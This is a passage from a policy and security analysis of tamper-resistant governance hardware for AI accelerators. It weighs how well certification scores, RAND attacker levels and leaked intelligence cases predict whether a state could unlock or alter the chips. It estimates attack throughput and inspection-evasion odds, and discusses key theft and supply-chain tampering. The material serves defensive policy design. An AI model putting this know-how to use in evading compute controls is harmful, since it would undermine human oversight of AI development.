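The required score has to remain adequate long after the evaluation. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, and that widespread deployment would take another 4 years. A design that only just meets the requirement at the start could face attackers with tools five and a half to eight years newer by the time it is widely deployed.

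In the earlier example, cheaper tools and faster methods lowered the shielded chip's total score from 31 to 23, and the exploitation part of that score from 14 to 10. A chip would have to start at 39 and 18 to still meet minimums of 31 and 14 after losses of that size. Those losses are specific to the example, so the regulator should ask laboratories which tools and methods are likely to improve before choosing a margin.

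It would be reasonable to reassess a mechanism that controls thousands of accelerators every year, and also whenever someone publishes a relevant attack or a key tool becomes easy to rent. The laboratory could update its estimates of time and cost each year and repeat the physical tests only when something important has changed.

The regulator should also decide in advance what happens if a chip fails. Replacing thousands of accelerators may be impractical, and a firmware update cannot add a missing shield. More frequent inspections, shorter licences or a limit on how many affected accelerators one owner may connect could reduce the risk until newer chips replace them. If these measures are in the original licence, the owner cannot refuse them later as new conditions.

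## Why a high score does not show resistance to a state laboratory

A chip can meet every minimum score proposed so far and still be vulnerable to a state laboratory, a government-backed facility with top failure-analysis equipment, many specialists and help from intelligence services. Attack-potential points measure the effort for an attacker who must first find the people and machines, which a state laboratory already has.

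### A 33-point attack

Suppose a governance mechanism has a published design and a different key in every chip, and the easiest attack on it scores as follows.

| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | More than a month | 5 | Less than a week | 4 |
| Expertise | Several kinds of experts | 7 | One expert | 4 |
| Design knowledge | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
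| Samples | Fewer than ten | 0 | Fewer than ten | 0 |
| Equipment | Several bespoke machines | 7 | One bespoke machine | 6 |
| Sum | | 19 | | 14 |

The total of 33 falls in the High range, so the chip passes AVA_VAN.5 for this attack path. It also meets the separate minimum of 14 points for exploitation.

Expertise and equipment account for 24 of the 33 points. They are an obstacle for a company that would have to recruit the experts and buy the machines. For a state laboratory that has both, the main remaining obstacle is time, which accounts for only 9 points. If ten specialists on $200,000 a year spent three months developing the attack, their salaries would come to $500,000.

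Another chip could get the same AVA_VAN.5 label with an attack that also scores 33 but is far harder for a state to carry out. Suppose the attack takes more than four months to develop and more than four months to repeat on each chip. It needs one expert with specialised equipment in both phases, and uses up about 20 chips during development. Time and samples account for 17 of the 33 points. Unlocking 5,000 chips in a year would take at least 1,700 test benches running in parallel, however skilled the staff.

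### RAND's attacker levels

The JIL table has no step above High, so an attack that would strain a criminal group can get the same rating as one that would strain a government. RAND's scale of attackers extends higher. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined it in 2024 for a report on protecting AI models from theft, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces it. Each level describes the rough size of one operation.

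| Level | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Hobbyists | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Major criminal groups and industrial spies | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
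| 5 | The most capable states, for their top priorities | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Level 3 also includes insiders, who have less money and skill but can already get at sensitive material.

The RAND levels cover operations of every kind, including hacking and bribery, so they do not convert into points, but they show roughly where the JIL table stops distinguishing between attacks. Ten professionals working for six months put in five person-years. That is enough for the table's top time category, and such a team could include several kinds of experts and rent several bespoke machines. A thousand people working for three years put in 3,000 person-years, 600 times as much. An attack that needed all that work might earn no more points than one that needed five person-years, and even a chip at the table's 67-point ceiling would get no higher label.

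According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the top countries can each run more than 100 level-4 operations a year. A mechanism that a state could defeat for $10 million is therefore exposed to routine intelligence work as well as to a rare national effort. RAND is also cautious about defenses against the top level. It says a system at its fourth security level "can likely thwart" most level-4 operations, but only that a system at its fifth "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most level-5 operations.

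### Years of classified work on Apple's chips

Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show how one state went about attacking commercial chips. The Intercept (2015) reported that the CIA sponsored an annual conference, starting in 2006, for people trying to get around new security features. Researchers from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, presented work on Apple's products there.

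Two talks in 2011 were about extracting a secret key from Apple's A4 processor. The key was the same in every device with that processor, including the iPhone 4 and the original iPad. *Differential Power Analysis on the Apple A4 Processor* described a side-channel method that left the phone working, and *Secure key extraction by physical de-processing of Apple's A4 processor* described a method that took the chip apart. According to the second talk's abstract, the agencies wanted the key because they relied on a very small number of software flaws to get into Apple's devices, and Apple kept fixing them.

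The shared key would have decrypted the firmware that starts the device, so the researchers could have searched it for new flaws. It would not have unlocked users' data directly, because each device also had its own key, and Apple kept no copy of that key. An attacker would likewise need decrypted firmware to unlock FlexHEG's mesh-based enclosures.

The documents do not show whether either method worked, and the case is not an example of a High rating that failed. If the physical method had worked, the laboratory would have awarded no exploitation points, because all the devices shared the key. With fewer than ten samples and public information, identification would have scored between 15 and 19, which is Basic at most, so the design would have been rated weak under the JIL table.

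The Intercept also reports that, in 2010, researchers at the conference claimed they could extract the keys to BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, from trusted platform modules. The smartcard rules cover this type of chip, but The Intercept does not say which modules the researchers attacked or whether those modules were certified.

The Apple case is more useful as evidence of how much effort a state will put in. In 2012, a US intelligence project for defeating commercial security products had $35 million and more than 200 staff, and it planned to develop new capabilities against 50 such products by the end of 2013. If one year's resources were divided evenly, each product would get $700,000 and four people, or 48 person-months of work. An evaluation laboratory has about three person-months to test a new chip, one-sixteenth as much. The resources were probably divided unevenly, since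 the project also worked on network protocols and other software, and an important chip could have received far more than the average.

These figures also show that a state's expert time is limited. A project with 50 targets has to choose among them, and an attack that occupies its best ion-beam operators for months delays other work. Points for scarce skills and tools therefore still indicate some protection for a low-priority target, but much less for a mechanism that limits the state's own AI programme.

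More testing time would not fully close the gap, because an evaluation laboratory can rate only the attacks it knows about or discovers. RAND's definition of level 5 assumes expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. Public research offers only a weak check on that assumption. *Let's Take it Offline* (Lisovets, Knichel and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum, 2021) described how side-channel analysis can speed up guessing attacks on the iPhone's user authentication. It appeared ten years after the Sandia talks but had a different goal, so the interval does not measure how far ahead the government researchers were.

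These documents describe American work, but Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Intercept that Chinese, Russian and Israeli researchers could quite likely find the same flaws. His inference is reasonable. Chipmakers need ion beams and electron microscopes to find defects in their own products, so any state with an advanced chip industry has people who can use them.

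### Keys and designs stolen outside the chip

A state may be able to steal a chip's secret keys without attacking the chip. The Intercept (2015) reported that the British agency GCHQ and the American NSA had stolen encryption keys for SIM cards, the small chips that identify a phone to its network. The supplier puts a different secret key on each card and sends a copy to the phone company, often in a file with the keys for a whole batch.

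GCHQ looked for SIM card keys in transit by searching the emails of people at phone companies and SIM card suppliers for technical terms that suggested a transfer. Many suppliers sent the key files with weak encryption, and some used none. In a two-week trial in 2010, GCHQ obtained 85,000 keys by searching six email accounts. It did not have to attack the cards, so their resistance to probing and side-channel attacks made no difference.

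Gemalto, then the world's largest SIM card maker, investigated and agreed that an operation by the two agencies "probably happened", but said the operation breached only office networks and could not have led to a massive theft of keys. According to The Next Web (2015), Gemalto also said it had never sold SIM cards to four of the twelve phone companies named in the documents, including the Somali company from which GCHQ reportedly took 300,000 keys.

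Gemalto had a commercial interest in playing down the damage, and the GCHQ staff who wrote the documents may have exaggerated their success. But in both accounts, the operation was meant to intercept keys as suppliers and phone companies exchanged them. The Somali keys could have come from another supplier.

Giving each chip its own key prevents many class breaks, but it did not help here because copies of thousands of keys were sent together. The same could happen to accelerators whose makers install secret keys at the factory, as Nvidia does with the H100. A safer design would have each chip generate its own key pair and never release the private key. The factory would then handle only public keys, which are useless to a thief.

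That change would not protect design secrets. If only a few people had access to the 33-point chip's design, and the attack required it, the score would rise by 9 points to 42. A state that recruited one of them would face the original 33-point attack again. The security experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about protecting AI research secrets consistently named human intelligence as their greatest concern. Their list of methods includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. The evaluation laboratory's confidential report would also be an attractive target, because it describes the attack paths that came closest to succeeding.

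A state could also interfere with chips before their owner receives them. This worries Ansari more than the alteration of finished chips, because one back door would spread to an entire production run. According to Ansari, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced processors as of 2023. That leaves few places to guard, but a successful attack on any of them could affect a large share of the world's accelerators.

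An attacker could also tamper with the complex software that chip designers depend on, so that it inserts a flaw that is absent from the source files they check. The Intercept reports that Sandia researchers made a similar change to Xcode, the program that developers use to write iPhone apps, so that it could add a back door to every app built with it. It is unclear how the agencies would have persuaded developers to use the modified version.

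The JIL score covers none of these attacks. ENISA limits the score to the operational behaviour of the device, and inspections of the developer's sites affect it only through the points for secret information. A regulator therefore needs separate evidence that finished chips match the approved design, such as the scans of randomly selected chips that Petrie and Aarne propose.

### Whether thousands of chips are too many for a state

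Ansari claims that even a state could not plausibly alter thousands of chips one at a time. Whether that is right depends on how long each chip takes and how many chips there are.

If each repetition in the 33-point example takes three eight-hour working days, one ion-beam machine run around the clock by three operators in shifts could alter one chip a day, or 250 in a working year. The following table assumes that each machine costs $3 million and every alteration succeeds.

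| Chips altered in a year | Machines | Operators | Cost of the machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 1 | 3 | $3 million |
| 5,000 | 20 | 60 | $60 million |
| 100,000 | 400 | 1,200 | $1.2 billion |

Altering 100,000 chips in a year would exceed both the staff and the budget of RAND's level 5, so Ansari's argument holds at that scale. It fails for 5,000 chips, because the machines would add only 22% to the $275 million cost of buying that many accelerators at $55,000 each. A level-4 operation with $10 million could buy three machines and alter 750 chips a year, or more if it already owned some machines.

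A few thousand chips can be enough to train a capable model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 accelerators, a number that nine machines could alter in a year. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that one large training run could be spread across several sites with about 5,000 chips each, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. The latest models may need many more chips, but a state's secret military system would not necessarily need to match them.

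Petrie's security blocks make Ansari's argument much stronger. If a machine needs an hour for each of a chip's 5,000 blocks, a state would need about 4,200 machines, costing $12.5 billion in total, to alter 5,000 chips in a year. It would need fewer if it automated the work or found a weakness that the blocks share.

The argument does not apply to class breaks, whether they come from a shared secret or a firmware flaw. A large number of chips protects a mechanism only if the easiest way to defeat it is to do physical work on each chip.

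### When evidence of tampering is enough

Ansari argues that governance hardware does not need to withstand a state laboratory as long as an attack leaves evidence that others can find later. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors use seals, cameras and records to detect whether nuclear material has been diverted. For accelerators, Ansari suggests inspections, cross-sections of chips, and checks for inconsistencies in a chip registry.

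This is a realistic standard for a state that wants to appear compliant. Such a state has to hide every alteration, because inspectors need to find only one. Suppose a state has 100,000 declared accelerators and secretly alters 2,000. If inspectors choose chips at random and recognise every alteration, they need to examine only about 150 to have a 95% chance of finding an altered chip. If they recognise only half of the alterations, they need about 300. Cutting a chip open destroys it, so cutting open 300 would cost $16.5 million in accelerators at $55,000 each. Major powers could afford that as part of an agreement, and inspectors could use X-rays or other non-destructive checks first.

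The calculation assumes the altered chips are among those inspectors can choose from, so inspectors would need an accurate inventory and would have to collect any chips reported as broken. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, without any new chip technology. They also argue that physical access can often replace technical security that does not exist yet. For example, if a state extracted a chip's key and used it to fake the chip's location, an inspector who visited the approved data centre would find an empty slot.

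Tamper evidence is a weaker safeguard when the asset is a secret. A side-channel attack may leave no mark on the chip, and the method in the Sandia talk was designed to keep the phone working. An attack that destroys the chip may also go unnoticed if every chip shares the secret, because the state then needs only one. If the state attacks one chip out of 100,000 and leaves it in place, a random sample of 300 has only a 0.3% chance of including it.

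A state may also refuse inspections. Ansari points out that the IAEA works with the consent of its member states and cannot shut down their facilities remotely. Refusal would alert other governments, which could stop selling chips to that state or impose sanctions. But the accelerators it already had would keep working unless their mechanisms limited them. Expiring licences could stop them within days or weeks, so the state would openly try to remove the licence check.

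The chip's resistance would then determine how long other governments had to respond. In the 33-point example, a state with 20 machines could unlock about 1,250 chips in three months and 5,000 in a year. The months spent on identification might not add to the delay, because the state could have developed the attack in secret beforehand, using a handful of chips. Nuclear negotiators use a similar measure, breakout time, for how quickly a state could produce enough material for a bomb after abandoning its commitments. A delay of a year could be valuable even if the state eventually unlocked every chip.

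The US military also designs for delay, since enemies can capture its weapons and foreign buyers can take them apart. Under a 2015 Defense Department directive, anti-tamper measures are meant to prevent or delay the exploitation of critical technology, and the Air Force is in charge of the programme for the whole department. The detailed technical guidance is not public, so a civilian regulator cannot simply adopt its requirements, and rival governments would be unlikely to trust a standard they could not read.

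### Repairing the ratings

#### Bands above High

Certification authorities could divide the High band and add categories for attacks that take more than a year or need dozens of experts, but a laboratory with three person-months to evaluate a chip cannot tell whether breaking it would take ten person-years or a hundred. If the laboratory finds no working attack, it has little basis for choosing between the higher bands.

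Higher bands would therefore need much longer tests, but the cost per chip could still be low. A test on the scale of RAND's level 4 would cost about $10 million, or $10 per chip if spread over a million accelerators. At the same volume, a $1 billion test would add $1,000, or about 2%, to the cost of a $55,000 accelerator. It would be hard, though, to find the thousand suitable people such a test would need.

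An easier change would be to publish a subtotal for time and samples alongside the total, since the laboratory already has these numbers. The two 33-point attacks described earlier would have subtotals of 9 and 17. The subtotal would still be a rough guide, because a state with better methods might also need less time than the laboratory estimated.

#### Tests by government laboratories

Government laboratories could test a mechanism with classified techniques and experts whom private laboratories cannot hire. Their results would be the most direct evidence of whether a state could defeat it. But a government might keep a flaw secret in order to use it. Soghoian made this complaint about the research on Apple's products, saying that the US government left Apple's customers exposed to other governments by exploiting flaws instead of reporting them.

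An international agreement would make this conflict of interest worse. If the United States and China used the same mechanism, either could benefit from hiding a flaw that let it unlock its own accelerators. Laboratories in countries with few accelerators would have less reason to hide such a flaw. Public contests with large prizes could also help, since outsiders would be paid for reporting flaws.

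Government approval does not guarantee security either. Anderson and Kuhn's examples of vulnerable devices include one that a government signals agency had called "the most secure processor generally available". An agency may overlook a flaw, or may have examined the device for a different use. A regulator should ask what the government laboratory tried and how long it spent, even if the techniques must stay secret.

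#### Cost and throughput

The most useful change to the rating for accelerators would be to report how fast a well-equipped attacker could unlock them. The fleet-cost formula already gives the cost per chip, but a state may care less about money than about time. For each successful attack path, the evaluation laboratory could report the machine hours and operator hours per chip, the share of chips that break, and which steps several teams could do in parallel.

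A regulator could then set a requirement such as "a state laboratory with 20 ion-beam machines must need at least two years to unlock 5,000 accelerators". The 33-point chip would fail, because that laboratory could finish in one year. For the chip to pass, each repetition would have to take at least 48 machine hours instead of 24. That change would add no points in the JIL table, since both times count as less than a week.

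The number of machines in the requirement would depend on a judgement about the attacker, which intelligence agencies could revise without repeating the tests on the chip. The hours per chip would come from experiments, but a state might have faster methods than the testing laboratory. A regulator could allow for this by requiring a longer delay than it needs and by inspecting random samples of chips to check whether anyone has already begun attacking them.
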